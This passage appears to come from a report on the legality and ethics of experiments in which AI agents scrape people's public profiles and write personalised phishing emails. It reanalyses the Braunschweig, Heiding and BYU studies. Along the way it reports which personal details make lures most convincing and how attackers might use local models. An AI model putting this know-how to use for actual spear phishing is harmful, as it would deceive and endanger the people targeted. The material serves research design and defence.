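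Lin suggests repeating the experiment with people who consent beforehand and comparing the click rates. The comparison would give a European team some of the evidence it needs to argue that volunteers are not an adequate substitute.

### India and Canada

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 excludes personal data that the person has made public, or that someone else has published under a legal obligation. If the lecturer wrote about her diagnosis on an open blog, the Act would not apply to that information. Under the GDPR, the same post would lift only the special prohibition on health data, and every other duty would remain. The running club had no legal duty to post her race time, so the Indian Act would probably cover that detail, although California law would treat it as public. The Act does not make clear how to treat a guess that a model derives from excluded data.

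India has a generous research exemption for the data its Act covers. The Act does not apply to processing necessary for research if nobody uses the data to make a decision specific to the person it describes and the researchers follow government standards. Those standards, in rules published in November 2025, include security measures and limits on how much data is processed and how long it is stored. A team that met them could search for the lecturer without her consent and without notifying her, but it could not tell her head of department that she had clicked, for use in a decision about her. Under the government's November 2025 timetable, the Act's main duties were due to start in May 2027.

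Canada takes almost the opposite approach. Its federal privacy law for business, PIPEDA, generally requires a person's knowledge and consent, and a regulation lists the only kinds of public information that a company may collect without them. The list includes professional directories, public registries and court records, but only for uses directly related to the reason the information appears there. It also includes publications such as newspapers and magazines, if the person supplied the information. An interview the lecturer gave to a newspaper would qualify. Her entry in a staff directory probably would not, because deceiving her is not directly related to the university's reason for publishing it.

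In 2021 Canadian privacy commissioners rejected an argument by the facial-recognition company Clearview AI that photographs on social media were publicly available in this sense. But in 2025 an Alberta court found that a similarly narrow list in the province's own law restricted freedom of expression too much.

Canada's PIPEDA lets a company use or disclose personal information for scholarly research without consent if the research needs it, getting consent is impracticable, and the company informs the Privacy Commissioner first. This exception does not cover collection, so a company could reuse some of its existing records but could not rely on research to scrape new profiles covertly. University research usually falls outside PIPEDA and under provincial law. Universities with federal research funding also follow a national ethics policy, which can allow deception in minimal-risk research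 if participants are debriefed and, where possible, can withdraw their data.

### When targets live in several countries

A team cannot choose the most convenient of these laws by choosing where to work. Under Article 3 of the GDPR, a university established in the EU must follow the regulation wherever its targets are, so a team in Lyon could not avoid it by testing staff in Texas.

The GDPR also applies to a team with no European base if it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. The regulation's explanatory text on monitoring mentions tracking people online and then profiling them to analyse or predict their preferences and behaviour. Researchers in Boston who test staff in Lyon come close to that description if their agent compiles a profile to predict what will make someone click and they then log whether the person did. They could argue that one email and one click hardly amount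 to monitoring, and the EDPB accepts that not all online data collection does. The case for applying the GDPR is weaker if the team records only job titles and never sends the lures.

Protection depends on where the person is, not on nationality. An American postdoctoral researcher in Lyon is protected, but a French professor spending the year in Boston is not if the Boston team searches for him and tests him there. Approval from an American board does not change this, because the Common Rule expressly leaves foreign laws unaffected. The UK GDPR has a matching rule on monitoring people in Britain. India's Act applies abroad only in connection with offering goods or services to people in India, so it would probably not cover a foreign team that only sent lures there.

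A Boston team covered by the GDPR may also have to appoint a representative in the EU, unless it is a public body or its processing is occasional and low-risk. If the team has no EU establishment, it has no single lead authority, and the regulator in each country where it has targets can investigate.

Sorting people by country is hard in practice because the agent may have to look someone up before the team knows which law restricts that search. The team can reduce this problem by sampling from institutions in known countries and treating anyone whose location is unclear as protected by the strictest rules that might apply.

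Different rules can also distort the results. If staff in Lyon receive an announcement three months before the test and staff in Texas receive none, a lower click rate in Lyon may reflect the announcement rather than a difference between the two groups. The team could give everyone the same notice. If it cannot, it should compare personalised with generic lures within each country. It should still be cautious about comparing that difference across countries, since an announcement that mentions web pages may make people especially wary of personalised emails.

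| Regime | Are public profiles covered? | What permits collection? | Must people be told? | What does research status change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Usually a public task for universities and legitimate interests for companies | Yes, but notice about scraped pages can wait if it would spoil the test | It eases reuse and access requests, but rules out substantial distress and measures against individuals |
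| California, large companies | Mostly no, though inferences are | Public details need no permission | Not about public details, but normally about clicks | Little, since the exception to deletion requires informed consent |
| US Common Rule | Generally not until the team contacts the target | Board approval, with consent or a waiver | Beforehand, or normally afterwards if the board waives consent | The rule applies only to research |
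| India, main duties set for May 2027 | Not if the person published them | Consent or the research exemption, in most cases | Not under the research exemption | It lifts the Act's duties if the team follows the standards and makes no decision about the person |
| Canada, companies under federal law | Yes, apart from a short list | Consent, unless the source is on the list | Generally yes | It can permit use without consent, but not collection |

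## A German university field test on scraped staff profiles

The largest field test of AI-personalised phishing so far took place under the GDPR, at TU Braunschweig in Germany. Czybik and colleagues, mainly from Berlin and Bochum, scraped public details about the university's staff without asking them individually, and sent AI-personalised lures to 3,310 of them. They report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. That figure is too high, because it compares people who have a public presence with people who mostly do not. Among people with a public presence, the researchers' own data give a factor of about 1.8.

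### Who received which lure

The university had 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. The team found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of them. The other 3,731 could receive only generic lures. Half of them got a human-written password reminder modelled on the university's earlier phishing training, and half got an AI-written invitation to a staff survey.

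From the 4,010 people with public information, the team drew 100 at random to receive hand-written personalised lures. A senior security researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email. For the other 3,910, a model compiled a profile from the first five search results. The team then sorted them into three groups of about 1,300 by profile length. In each group it picked 200 people at random to receive one of the two generic lures, which left 3,310 for the AI-personalised ones.

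The personalised lures all came from invented senders outside the university and mostly dealt with academic matters, such as conferences and collaborations. A week before the first lure, the university told all staff that phishing training was coming. The lures went out over two weeks, and the debriefing followed a week after the last one. Anyone who clicked saw a page that explained the exercise and linked to a questionnaire. Only 19 people completed it, which was too few to determine why people clicked.

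The team sent an AI-personalised lure to 3,310 people, and 330 clicked (10.0% of emails sent). Among people whose emails were delivered, 65 of 1,735 clicked the AI-written generic lure (3.7%), 79 of 1,918 clicked the hand-written generic lure (4.1%), and 24 of 99 clicked the hand-written personalised lures (24.2%). The hand-written personalised lures had by far the highest click rate, but one person wrote all of them, and with only 99 recipients the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

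### Comparing like with like

The published 10.0% rate for AI-personalised emails uses a different denominator from the rates for generic lures. As a share of emails delivered, the AI-personalised rate is 330 of 3,177, or 10.4%, so the published figure slightly understates the effect.

A much larger problem has the opposite effect and inflates the factor of 2.74. That factor compares everyone who received a personalised lure, including the 99 who got a hand-written one, with everyone who received a generic lure. Of the 3,653 people in the generic group, 3,106 had no public information under their address. Their click rate on generic lures was 3.6% of emails delivered, against 5.9% among people with public information. Some people without public information may hardly use their university mailbox, and a larger share of the emails sent to this group failed to arrive.

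The 600 people with public information who received generic lures allow a fairer comparison. The team included them to detect this kind of bias but did not use them to recalculate its headline figure. The table gives that recalculation, using the click counts in the appendix. All rates are based on the number of emails delivered, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

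| Comparison | Clicks on personalised lures | Clicks on generic lures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All personalised lures, including hand-written ones, against all generic lures | 354 of 3,276 (10.8%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.74 (2.27 to 3.31) |
| AI-personalised lures against all generic lures | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.64 (2.18 to 3.19) |
| AI-personalised against generic lures, only people with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.78 (1.25 to 2.52) |
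| The same, shortest profiles | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.32 (1.24 to 4.32) |
| The same, medium profiles | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.82 (1.03 to 3.22) |
| The same, fullest profiles | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.16 (0.61 to 2.21) |

The like-for-like personalisation advantage is therefore a factor of 1.78, or about 4.5 percentage points (2.3 to 6.8). Using emails sent for both groups would raise the ratio only to 1.87. AI personalisation clearly worked, but it did not nearly triple the click rate. The researchers write that an attacker can gain a factor of 2.74 "for users with public information", but their data show a smaller effect for those users. The version that Czybik and colleagues published in the August 2026 conference proceedings still gives 2.74.

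BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, gives yet another factor, 2.4, in *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement written for the same conference. The announcement does not explain the figure, and its subtitle describes the emails as three times as effective. The 2.4 most likely comes from dividing the published 10.0% for AI-personalised lures by the 4.1% for the hand-written generic lure. The researchers also use 2.4 for the advantage of hand-written personalised lures over AI-personalised ones (24.2% against 10.0%), so the institute may have mixed up the two. Either way, 2.4 is not a correction of 2.74, because it is still not based on a comparison of similar people.

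Even the 1.78 does not isolate the effect of personal details. The two kinds of lure also differed in topic and sender, and a lecturer may find a conference more interesting than a password reminder whether or not the email mentions her research. Some generic lures are also harder to spot than others. In the university campaign described in *Awareness-Kampagne zu Phishingmails*, Lechtermann, Lanfer and Aschenbruck classed a message from a parcel service as easy and one about a new campus card as difficult. At Braunschweig, the result depends on which generic lure is used for comparison. Among people with public information, the AI-personalised lures did 2.1 times as well as the password reminder but only 1.5 times as well as the AI-written survey invitation. The interval for the second ratio runs from 0.96 to 2.41, so on that comparison alone there might have been no advantage.

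A better control would have been a generic conference invitation from the same invented senders. It would have shown how much difference the lecturer's own details made when the topic already suited a university.

The lower ratio also means that a later experiment needs more people. It would need about 280 people in each group to detect a difference between click rates of 10% and 4%, but about 570 for the like-for-like rates of 10.4% and 5.9%. In the running example, the chance of detecting the difference would fall from about 75% to a little under 50%. A university that used the published rates to justify its search could therefore profile its staff without getting a clear answer.

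### Fewer clicks on the fullest profiles

The group with the longest profiles clicked on personalised lures only about half as often as the other two groups. Czybik and colleagues conclude that people with the most public information are the least likely to fall for AI-written spear phishing. There is little doubt that this group clicked less, since a difference this large would almost never arise by chance. It is much less certain that personalisation made less difference to them. The ratio measuring the advantage of personalised over generic lures was 1.16 in this group and about 2.05 in the other two combined, but only 32 people across all three groups clicked on a generic lure. With so few clicks, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in seven.

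The team sorted people by how much text the model had written about them, which is not quite the same as how much public information exists about them. A long profile may reflect a lecturer's long career, but it may also mean that the model merged her with someone of the same name, which the researchers say sometimes happened.

The researchers' explanation is that the model lost focus when it had a lot of material. They compared the wording of the web pages, profiles and emails, and found that longer profiles took less of their wording from the pages. The emails also drifted further from the profiles. In the group with the fullest profiles, 70% of emails shared almost none of the profile's most frequent words, compared with 62% and 65% in the other groups. These differences are small, and the typical email reused 17% of the profile's words in the fullest group and 18% in the others, which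 can hardly halve a click rate by itself.

Differences between recipients may explain part of the result. People with long profiles are probably more often senior academics, and professors who get several unsolicited conference invitations a week may delete another without reading it. This habit would not show up in responses to the generic lures, which concerned a password and a staff survey. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the researchers' own.

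There is better evidence that the small models were part of the problem. The team used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards. They used the smallest one to pick out the relevant details from each page. ChatGPT produced better profiles when the researchers tried it on a few people who had agreed to it. The hand-written lures also show that the same kind of web pages could support a much more effective email. A person given about twenty facts usually knows which one to mention, but a small model may use them all or produce only generalities.

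More capable systems may have closed this gap already. In an experiment on 101 participants, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found that fully automated emails and those from human experts both had a click rate of 54% (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, 2026). Their tool produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases. The participants and emails differed from those at Braunschweig, so the two studies' click rates are not comparable.

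The Braunschweig result is encouraging for data minimisation but easy to overuse. A team could cite it to argue that a few facts are enough, without the lecturer's travel dates or her husband's employer. Research at Brigham Young University in Utah suggests that the choice of fact also matters. According to *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, a news report, job-related details were the most convincing, and people were 2.3 times as likely to click on a message that mentioned a co-worker as on one from a generic organisation. This suggests that one work-related detail may be more useful than a long list of hobbies, but mentioning a co-worker means using a detail about someone else, which a careful team would rather not collect.

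The Braunschweig team did not randomly assign profile length. People with short profiles differ from people with long ones, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if the team had cut a professor's profile down to three facts. A later team could test that by randomly choosing, for each person, whether to give the model the full profile or a short extract. Even a short profile required the team to save up to five web pages about its subject, so the result supports keeping less data but provides little evidence on whether a team could search less.

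If the small models caused the drop, the argument for short profiles will also weaken as models improve, because a stronger model might make good use of all twenty facts. A team that wants to estimate the worst case should expect this objection and test it on volunteers first.

The team could certainly have profiled fewer people. It sent AI-personalised lures to 3,310 people with public information but generic ones to only 600, and most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the small generic group. It could have estimated the overall ratio just as precisely with about 1,540 people instead of 3,724, if each group had about 770 successful deliveries. It would have needed more people to compare short and long profiles, but an equal split would have helped there too. The reported computing time covers all 4,010 people, which suggests that the model also wrote personalised lures for the 700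 who were due to receive something else.

### The safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Cost to the measurement |
|---|---|
| The data-protection offices of TU Braunschweig and TU Berlin approved the study. | None directly, though Braunschweig's privacy requirements were one reason for using local models. |
| The staff council approved the phishing training. | The council insisted on a briefing and on anonymous clicks, with the costs given below. |
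| The training was mandatory, and nobody could withdraw. | None. It kept cautious people in the sample. |
| The university briefed all staff a week before the first lure. | It probably lowered all click rates. Its effect on the ratio is unknown. |
| The models ran on local machines. | The profiles and lures were probably worse than a commercial model's. |
| The researchers read every email before sending it. | Almost none, since they withdrew only four. |
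| The team planned to delete all profiles and addresses at the end. | Nobody can later check how accurate the profiles were. |
| The team never linked clicks to individuals. | It could not tell which details, topics or mistakes affected people's response. |

Compulsory participation may seem an odd safeguard. It followed from the university's security policy, which allows nobody to opt out of phishing training, and from the decision to keep clicks anonymous. Anonymity meant that the university could not identify a lecturer's clicks to remove them at her request. The staff council wanted clicks to be anonymous so that no manager could punish an employee for clicking.

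The briefing had the most uncertain effect. It linked to training material and told staff to delete suspicious emails, even if they thought an email was only part of the exercise. The researchers cite an earlier field experiment by Baillon and colleagues, in which people who had received no warning clicked more often. They reasonably infer that real attacks would achieve higher click rates, but it does not follow that personalisation would have an even greater impact, as they also claim. For example, if the rate for generic lures doubled without a briefing, from 5.9% to 11.8%, while the rate for personalised ones rose by half, from 10.4% to 15.6%, the ratio of personalised to generic clicks would fall from about 1.8 to 1.3. A warning could just as well make people suspicious of crude messages but leave them open to tailored ones, in which case the measured ratio is too high.

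BIFOLD says that participants knew in advance they were taking part in a study, which is a stronger claim than the researchers make. The briefing described in the paper was about phishing training, so staff who read it had no particular reason to think that anyone was searching the web for information about them.

Using local models only partly limited the experiment's realism, because the team also wanted to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services for fear of discovery. The measured click rate is realistic for that attacker but too low for one willing to use a stronger hosted model.

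Recording clicks anonymously probably limited the scientific analysis more than any other safeguard. With coded records, the team could have checked whether the failed lures were the ones with wrong details, and so whether small models or wary professors explain the result for long profiles. But such records could have revealed who clicked, which the staff council had ruled out. Because the test took place at people's workplace, the team was probably right to give up the extra analysis.

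### No ethics board and no stated legal ground

No ethics board reviewed the experiment. Czybik and colleagues say that neither TU Braunschweig nor their own institute has an institutional review board, which they describe as common in Europe. But TU Braunschweig and TU Berlin both have ethics committees for some research on people. At TU Berlin, a committee in the faculty for electrical engineering and computer science reviews only projects that measure human behaviour, such as surveys and behavioural experiments, and only if a professor of that faculty is responsible for them. At TU Braunschweig, questions about experiments with a psychological background go to the Ethics Commission for Life Sciences, according to the university's *Ethical aspects of research on humans*.

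It is uncertain whether either committee would have accepted a phishing test. TU Berlin's *Fragenkatalog der Selbstauskunft* (2024), a self-assessment for researchers, asks whether participation is voluntary, whether participants are fully informed about the study's aims, and whether they may stop at any time without giving reasons. The Braunschweig team would have had to answer no to all three. The project could still have gone ahead, since ethics committees do approve deception, but the team would have had to explain why the deception was necessary.

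The omission is not unusual for the field. ZEVEDI's *Zur forschungsethischen Begutachtung von KI Forschungsprojekten*, a paper from a German centre for responsible digitalisation, says that standards of research ethics are not yet firmly established in computer science. Still, Czybik and colleagues evidently see the value of ethics reviews, since they share their software only with security institutions and academic partners, and only after "appropriate ethical review".

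Of the bodies that examined the study, the data-protection offices looked at the handling of data, the staff council represented the employees, and the security office wanted effective training. None of them was specifically responsible for judging whether the scientific knowledge justified deceiving people.

The researchers also do not say which of the six lawful bases in Article 6 they relied on to collect the profiles. They write that all processing complied with the GDPR and state law, and that they needed and obtained approval from both data-protection officers. Under the GDPR, these officers advise the controller and monitor compliance. Their approval is good evidence that somebody competent checked the plan, but it is not a lawful basis for processing.

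Nobody gave consent and both universities are public, so their legal basis was most likely a task in the public interest, perhaps with a separate basis for the training. They may well have recorded this internally, but another university that wants to copy the experiment cannot tell from the paper which law permitted it or how the team showed that it needed real profiles. The researchers call the data sensitive but mention no filter for facts about health, religion or politics. They manually removed inappropriate emails, but any such facts would already have been in the profiles by then.

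### The researchers' justification and the best objection to it

Czybik and colleagues defend the lack of consent by citing the Menlo Report, a 2012 American guide to ethics in computing research. Under its principle of beneficence, the benefits of research should outweigh the harm. They argue that the extra risk was minimal, because the staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway and the team checked every personalised one. Nobody faced a penalty for clicking. In return, organisations learned how cheaply an attacker can personalise emails on a large scale. The researchers admit that anonymity and the right to withdraw conflicted, and describe their solution as one possible compromise rather than a model for others.

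This is a good defence of the emails but a much weaker one of the profiles. The ordinary training would have sent the lecturer a password reminder without searching for her name, saving five pages about her or having a model summarise her interests. The profiling was an additional intrusion on 4,010 people, including those who received a generic lure and those who never clicked, and reading the emails for offensive content does not reduce it.

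Anonymity also does not explain why staff could not opt out before the search. An opt-out would have required only a list of addresses to skip. Staff on that list could still have received the generic lure, so the training would have remained mandatory for everyone and the clicks anonymous.

The university had already warned everyone about phishing, so the experiment never measured completely unsuspecting people. Offering this opt-out could still have made staff wary of personalised lures in particular, but a general notice months earlier might have done little to distort the results further. The researchers do not discuss such a notice, nor do they mention telling people at the debriefing what the search had found about them.

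The experiment could also harm the university as a workplace. A report on simulated phishing by researchers from Karlsruhe and Bochum covers trust and employees' confidence as well as data protection. In a press release distributed by idw, a German science news service, the Karlsruhe professor Boehm warns that such campaigns create security problems of their own and strongly affect the culture of trust in a company. Ordinary training raises the same concern, but a lecturer who learns that her employer helped outsiders compile a profile of her may take it more personally than a fake password reminder. The staff council's approval matters here because the council represents her, but the researchers who ran the field test describe it mainly as approval of the training and of making it mandatory.

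On balance, the team protected people well once they had clicked, but it did rather poorly at protecting them before it searched for them. Whether it needed to search without asking depends on how volunteers would have responded to the same lures. The team tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, but it compared only their profiles and did not measure clicks, so this trial does not show how volunteers would have responded.

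## Volunteers who supply their profiles or permit a search

Whether a university needs to search for information about its staff without asking them depends on what it could learn from volunteers. When volunteers permit a search, the team has to find the right person and pick out usable facts, as an attacker would. Having volunteers supply their own profiles on a form skips those steps, so the experiment tests only what happens once someone has the details.

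The two designs also differ in how much the volunteer knows. Someone who fills in a form knows exactly what she has handed over, but if she permits a search, neither she nor the researchers can know in advance what the agent will find.

### A search that starts from a sign-up form

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers on university campuses and university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants stated their affiliation and main field of work. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o then searched the web for information about those due to receive an AI-written lure, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile of each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the lures. Both were leading models in 2024 but are far behind those of late 2026.

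The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The click rates below are shares of emails sent, and the counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
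| Written by AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the control group's low click rate. The AI lures' click rate was 4.7 times as high, but the control group had only three clicks, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. The finding that AI did as well as human experts is much less certain, because the groups were so small that either AI or the experts could be more than 25 percentage points better.

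The factor of 4.7 is also a poor measure of the personalisation advantage, because the control email differed from the example AI lure in what it offered and how well it was written, as well as in its use of personal details. The researchers adapted the control email from real spam that offered a research workshop for a fee, and toned down the text until email programs stopped blocking it. The AI lure proposes a research collaboration.

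The human experts' email makes a better comparison. Everyone in that group received essentially the same invitation to join a research project, which suited people from any discipline. The AI lures showed no advantage over it (a ratio of 1.0, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.7), so a topic that appealed to almost anyone at a university did about as well as facts about each person. The sample is too small to show that personal details add nothing, and a formatting mistake may have raised the experts' click rate. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link extended over the last 25 words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended, though chance could explain the difference.

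About 40% of participants' survey responses in the two AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and none for the control.

The researchers also scored the 51 profiles their agent had compiled and judged 45 (88%) correct and sufficient. Four described the right person but contained little useful information, and two described someone else. The sign-up form helped because it gave each person's affiliation and field, which made even people with common names easy to identify. Maroni's system, which started from an email address alone, picked the wrong person far more often. This help is realistic for an attacker working through a university staff directory, who would also know people's fields, but less so for one working from a list of stolen addresses.

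These participants probably agreed to less than the word "volunteers" suggests. The sign-up survey described the study but told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". It did not mention phishing, and the researchers also did not disclose that they would track clicks and fake the sender's address. The university's ethics board approved this deception, participants received a full explanation afterwards, and none complained. According to the researchers, the briefing said that the emails would be based on information the participants provided. Their account does not mention telling participants that an agent would search the web for more. If they were not told, they volunteered to receive emails but did not know about the search.

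An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), reports that only 60 of the 101 participants were active after signing up, meaning that they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have opened the email, so the click rates among people who read it were probably higher. But dividing the clicks by 60 would overcorrect, because everyone who clicked counts as active.

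### Messages written from volunteers' own answers

For *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), Francia, Taylor and colleagues at Brigham Young University in Utah asked volunteers directly for personal details. In a survey, 41 people described their job, their hobbies and a possession they had recently posted about on social media. Students and GPT-4 then wrote text messages from the same information. About a month later, 25 of the volunteers returned for an interview, and each received 12 printed messages written for them, half by students and half by the model. They ranked the messages by how likely they were to click and marked the point where they would stop clicking.

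The volunteers said they would click on 38% of the messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about the item they had posted. The figures were 28% for AI-written messages and 21% for those written by students, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every message was personalised, so the study cannot measure how much personalisation adds. The results suggest that job details are the most worth collecting, which helps with data minimisation because a person's job is usually less private than their leisure or their home.

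Accurate details did not guarantee accurate messages. Of the 25 participants, 17 found something in the messages that did not suit them. One received a message about dancing but no longer danced, and two noticed that a message named a colleague who did not exist. Having participants supply their own profiles avoids search errors, but new errors can still enter when the messages are written.

A later study from the same university included a less personalised baseline. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, surveyed 180 working adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each participant gave their name, workplace, job title and responsibilities, and the first name of a co-worker and a project the two shared. During the survey, GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants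 knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

| Level | Details given to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
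| 4 | Also co-worker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only Level 4 clearly increased the share of people who said they would open the link. That share was 11 percentage points higher than at Level 1, or about 1.35 times as high. The average rating rose by 7.6 points (4.1 to 11.1). Among responses other than opening the link, the share for reporting the email fell from 37% to 28%, and the share for deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behaved like this at work, personalisation would also make it harder for a security office to learn about an attack, and click rates alone would not show this effect.

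Either the co-worker's name or the shared project could have caused the rise, because the model received both details only at Level 4. When a named person mentioned the participant's co-worker, 47.3% of responses were to open the link, compared with 31.0% when the email came from a department or organisation. All 300 of the emails that used a co-worker in this way were at Level 4, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two details.

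The model also chose who the email appeared to come from. The published percentages imply that participants would have opened the link in only 12 of the other 58 emails at Level 4 (21%), a lower share than at Level 1. Giving the model more facts therefore did not help in every case, and the choice of sender may have mattered a great deal. To separate these effects, a team would have to vary the co-worker, the project and the sender independently.

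These results also cast doubt on the factor of 2.3 that a news report on the Brigham Young research gave for messages mentioning a co-worker. The percentages in *Engineered Persuasion* give a factor of 1.5. The paper's closest figure is 2.29, but this compares the odds of choosing the link at Level 4 with those at Level 1. Odds are the chance of choosing the link divided by the chance of not choosing it, so they can more than double while the share of people who would click rises by only a third.

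### What consent settles and what it leaves open

If the volunteers' consent is valid, the team does not have to weigh its interests against theirs or argue that telling them would ruin the research, but its other duties still apply.

When volunteers are employees, their consent is easier to defend if another institution recruits them. The $5 that participants received in the Heiding experiment and the workplace survey is unlikely to undermine their consent.

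Volunteers can withdraw at any time. What the team did before then remains lawful, but it has to stop using their data and normally delete them. In a small experiment, withdrawals could change the result. If four of the 14 people who clicked on Heiding's AI lures had withdrawn, the click rate in that group would have fallen from 54% to 45%. Because the group had only 26 people, the team might be able to refuse erasure under the research exception. But it would also need another lawful basis for keeping the data, and volunteers who had been told they could leave at any time would have reason to feel misled. The team can avoid the problem by reducing the clicks to group totals soon after the test.

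A volunteer cannot consent on behalf of other people. In the workplace survey, every participant supplied information about a co-worker. Francia and colleagues recognised the problem, asked for first names only and told participants not to enter anything confidential. But a first name, an employer and a project will often identify someone. Under the GDPR, a university would need its own lawful basis for using the co-worker's details and would have to notify the co-worker unless an exception applied. It might be unable to notify them with only a first name.

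A team could avoid this by recruiting pairs of colleagues who both consent. Alternatively, the model could write the email with a placeholder, and software on the participant's device could insert the co-worker's name, so that neither the university nor the AI company would receive it. In the workplace survey, the participant's browser sent the details directly to OpenAI, which by default may keep such data for up to 30 days to monitor abuse.

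Searching for information about volunteers collects data on many more third parties than using profiles they supply. The sample profile in Heiding et al. (2024) has a section on the target's colleagues. Two of the study's 51 profiles described the wrong person, who had not volunteered. A team with permission to search for a lecturer still needs the same identity checks and limits on sources as in a covert search.

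The lecturer's own consent is also less certain if she does not know what the agent will find. The EDPB draft describes "dynamic consent", in which researchers ask for separate consent to each project, or part of one, once they know its purpose. She could first agree to the search, then look at the profile and decide whether the team may use it. This would give her control over the profile, but she would recognise the lure immediately. A reasonable compromise is to show her beforehand which websites the agent will search and which types of detail it will collect, let her cross out any she dislikes, and show her the finished profile after the test.

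Someone who expects marketing emails has not agreed to a phishing test, so a briefing like Heiding's would probably not produce valid consent under the GDPR. It would also breach Article 13. Security researchers often hide a study's purpose from participants, though. *Users really do respond to smishing* (2022), a study of phishing by text message, relied on "incomplete disclosure" and told participants the true purpose only at the end.

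A true but incomplete description of a study is easier to defend than a false one. The 70 participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) agreed to judge the quality and suspiciousness of emails, and did so. The researchers withheld only the study's focus on AI-generated phishing. A team that plans to send lures to volunteers can leave out less, because the deceptive email is the main thing the volunteers need to know about.

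### Why volunteers may respond differently

People who volunteer for a phishing study are unlikely to be typical of a university's staff. In Heiding's experiment, 28% of participants worked in or studied technology and computer science. In the workplace survey, 93% were somewhat or very confident that they could detect phishing. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because people who give a stranger their details for $5 may be less careful than average, while those who volunteer out of interest in online security may be more careful. If careful people ignore generic lures but still fall for personalised ones, the advantage of personalisation will also differ between volunteers and other staff.

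The briefing given to Heiding's participants may have made them more likely to click on personalised lures. They had signed up to receive emails based on their own information, so when one arrived about their research, they may have thought it was the email they had been promised and was safe to open. The spam-like control email would have fitted that expectation less well, so the briefing could have exaggerated the advantage of personalised lures over the control. Researchers usually assume that a warning makes people click less, and employees who had no warning did click more in the field experiment by Baillon and colleagues. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a phishing study in a company, received permission to skip informed consent on the assumption that employees who knew about it would change their behaviour.

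Volunteers who supply their own details may also recognise them in the lure. In the workplace survey, someone who had just written that she organises staff training might read an email about staff training a few minutes later. An unsuspecting employee might trust the email because a stranger would be unlikely to know this detail, but the volunteer knows she supplied it. Seeing her own words again might also make the email seem accurate and lead her to rate it more highly. A search avoids much of this problem because the lure can use facts that the volunteer never typed into a form.

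The details on a form are also better than what most attackers would find, because they are current, belong to the right person, and may include things that appear on no website, such as an internal project. Level 4 of the workplace survey is therefore closer to an attack by someone with inside information than to one based on a web search. But volunteers choose what to reveal, so a study based on their answers probably won't show whether a lure about a sick relative or a disciplinary hearing would work best.

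Both Brigham Young studies recorded what people said they would do. People may not want to admit that a message would fool them, or may overlook how carelessly they read messages on a crowded bus. In the text-message study, Francia and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the differences between types of message than in the percentages. The workplace survey also did not let participants choose to ignore an email, which is what many people would do with a doubtful one. It showed them no genuine emails, so "open the link" may have meant little more than "I can imagine falling for this". Heiding's experiment recorded real clicks, which is its main advantage over the other two.

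### Delays, decoys and undated tests

A long delay between the form and the lure gives volunteers time to forget their answers and relax. In the text-message study, volunteers waited a month while the messages were written, but nobody tested whether the delay changed their responses. An email experiment could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to wait either two weeks or three months, and using both personalised and generic lures in each group. If personalised lures had the same advantage after either delay, the team would have less reason to worry about the warning, though both groups might still be warier than people who had never signed up.

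By law, the university may keep the answers only for a limited period, which it has to justify in advance. A three-month delay should be easy to justify because it is part of the experiment. The schedule in the workplace survey would be harder to defend, since Francia and colleagues plan to delete the identifiable records by the end of May 2028, three years after they finished collecting data. Details also go out of date, as with the participant who no longer danced. The team could ask volunteers to update their answers, but this would remind them of the test.

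Decoy questions make it less obvious which answers the team will use. A form might ask 20 questions when the lure needs only two answers. If the other 18 are about the volunteer's family, travel and hobbies, the team is collecting personal data it does not need, which conflicts with data minimisation. It could ask about impersonal matters instead, such as which of two email layouts is easier to read. It could also discard the decoy answers on the volunteer's device before they reach the university. The team still has to explain on the form what it will do with the answers, even if the decoys hide which ones matter.

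A team that has not yet planned its experiment could rely on broad consent instead. The EDPB draft gives the example of an institute that sets up a panel of respondents for later social science studies, and it treats setting up the panel as processing for research. A university could create a similar panel for research on email security and design its phishing experiment a year later.

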